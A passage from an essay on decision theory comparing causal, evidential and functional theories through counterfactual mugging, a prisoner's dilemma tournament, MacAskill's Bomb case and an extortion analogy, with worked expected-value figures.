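Omega and No-mega don't cancel out if No-mega pays everyone who would refuse, because Omega pays only after heads. To match them more closely, suppose No-mega also tosses a coin and pays only after heads, and the agent is equally likely to meet either one. A policy of paying is then worth $2,475 on average and a policy of refusing $2,500, so refusing is still better by $25. The expected rewards are now equal, and the $25 is the average cost of handing over $100 when the agent meets Omega and the coin lands tails. An agent that thought the two cancelled out should therefore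 refuse.

But Omega and No-mega need not be equally likely. An agent that has reliable reports of Omega's games and has never heard of anyone meeting No-mega has good reason to expect Omega. If No-mega tosses a coin, paying is the better policy if the chance of meeting Omega is above about 50.3%.

Whether an agent should pay also depends on what it sets aside when it evaluates its policy, and the instruction to be updateless doesn't specify this. Omega's arrival is strong evidence that Omega exists. An agent that takes this into account but sets aside the result of the toss should pay. An agent that also sets aside Omega's arrival has to rely on whatever it thought about predictors beforehand, and it may never have thought about them.

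### What counts as a fair comparison

If a suitably chosen predictor can make any policy profitable, then one theory's winnings in one game prove little. Weatherson (2024) makes this point in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, arguing that for almost any two decision theories, we can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other. Weatherson also describes a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones. Evidential agents also lose money to the writer of the termite letter.

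Defenders of each theory have therefore tried to say which comparisons are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude predictors that reward an agent for how it decides instead of for what it chooses. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament* (Yudkowsky 2016) discusses Wei Dai's proposed counterexample to the claim that logical theories do at least as well as CDT in every problem that CDT counts as fair. In a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, 99 agents follow a logical decision theory and one follows CDT, and none can see the others' code. The 99 must all cooperate to avoid defecting against one another, so the CDT agent can defect against any of them.

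Suppose each agent plays one randomly chosen opponent. An agent scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The causal agent scores 3, while each of the others scores 2 × 98/99 on average, or about 1.98. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would score 1, so the causal agent does well only because the others don't reason as it does.

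The counterargument is a story about a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm would answer that the agent should pick up the bill. The logical agent leaves the bill alone, while the causal agent can take it. The two agents seem to be in the same situation, but only the logical agent's answer is connected to what Omega did. Similarly, in the tournament, only the logical agents' answers are connected to how 98 other players behave.

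Causal theorists have their own idea of fairness. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In Newcomb's problem, nearly all one-boxers face a full opaque box and nearly all two-boxers face an empty one. Among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Wells argues that the usual complaint about two-boxers' poverty therefore fails, and he presents a different problem in which he thinks a similar complaint succeeds against EDT.

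We can apply this standard to Newcomb's problem only if we hold the contents of the box fixed, as causal theorists do when they evaluate the choice. If we instead count everyone who faces the same predictor as having the same opportunity, we have to let the contents vary with the choice, as evidential and functional theorists do. So an appeal to fairness is unlikely to persuade anyone who is undecided between these views.

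Oesterheld and Conitzer try to avoid this difficulty. They agree that no theory can do best everywhere, because a problem can always reward agents just for following some other theory. But such a problem doesn't make an agent give up money it could have kept by walking away, whereas the Adversarial Offer does this to a causal agent. This makes the Adversarial Offer a better test of CDT than Newcomb's problem. It doesn't clearly help the case for going along with predictors, because in counterfactual mugging the agent that pays Omega after the coin lands tails gives up money it could have kept.

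### The predictor as another player

The case for pragmatic FDT includes a different account of why some agents accept such losses. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts only what the agent will actually do. Omega in counterfactual mugging and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker instead act on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. On this account, an agent dealing with Omega or the driver is playing a game in the game-theoretic sense, because it faces someone whose behaviour depends on how they expect the agent to respond.

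The Ultimatum Game is an example without a supernatural predictor. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Someone who rejects $1 out of $10 loses $1. But because people are willing to reject lopsided offers, proposers learn to make fairer ones.

Bomb, an example that MacAskill uses against FDT, tests this idea with much higher stakes. An agent must take either the Left box, which is free, or the Right box, which costs $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions has already put a deadly bomb in Left if it forecast that the agent would take Right. The predictor has left the agent a note saying that it forecast Right and put the bomb in Left.

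A causal agent takes Right and pays $100, as does an evidential agent that has read the note and believes it. A functional agent takes Left and dies. It reasons that if its procedure answers "Left" on reading such a note, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the bomb out. Let *D* be the amount in dollars at which the agent values its life:

| | Average cost before the prediction | Cost after reading a true note |
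|---|---|---|
| Take Left | *D*/10²⁴ | *D* |
| Take Right | about $100 | $100 |

Taking Left is the policy with the lower expected cost unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. But once the agent has read a true note, taking Left saves $100 and kills the agent.

The note turns Bomb into a game. An agent that takes Left on reading the note makes the note's forecast false, so the predictor has to work out how the agent would respond to a note it may never send, rather than simply foresee what will happen and write it down.

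A more realistic version replaces the predictor with an extortionist, who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The company recovers the data if it pays and suffers a large loss if it refuses. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted an attack and attracted bad publicity and police attention. The extortionist therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, refusing to taking Left, and the attack to the bomb and its note. A company with a policy of refusing is hardly ever attacked, but if the extortionist misjudges it, the company loses its data to avoid paying $100.

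This version makes the functional agent's choice easier to understand, but it doesn't show that refusing is always the better policy. Suppose the data is worth $1 million and the extortionist misjudges a company with probability *e*. A policy of refusing costs 1,000,000*e* on average, and a policy of paying costs 100(1 − *e*). If the extortionist is wrong 1% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs $99. Refusing is cheaper only if the extortionist is wrong less than about one time in 10,000. The error rate in Bomb is low enough to meet this condition easily.

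Critics of FDT judge the agent's choice in the branch it is in. The agent in Bomb has read the note, believes it, and chooses to die when it could have paid $100. Defenders instead judge the policy of taking Left. Almost everyone who would take Left never sees such a note and pays nothing, so defenders regard the one who dies as extremely unlucky with a policy that was worth having. The two sides can agree on every number in the table. According to the account that treats the predictor as a player, we can't tell which column matters from the meaning of "rational", and the dispute is an old one in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

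However, game theory doesn't clearly favour the defenders. One of its standard requirements, *subgame perfection*, requires a player's strategy to be the best one to follow from every point in the game, including points the players don't expect to reach. A strategy of taking Left after reading a true note fails this requirement if we count the note as such a point and the predictor's move as finished.

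It is also too easy to describe a predictor as a player, because we can invent preferences that make almost any rule for acting on a forecast the best response to that forecast. No-mega is therefore as much a player as Omega. An agent that thinks of predictors as players will consider how they respond to its policy, but it can't work out those responses without knowing which predictors exist and how accurate they are. The players in a game also don't need to share a decision theory. The extortionist can forecast from past behaviour whether a company will pay, and the company can use a causal, evidential or logical "if" to decide what to do.
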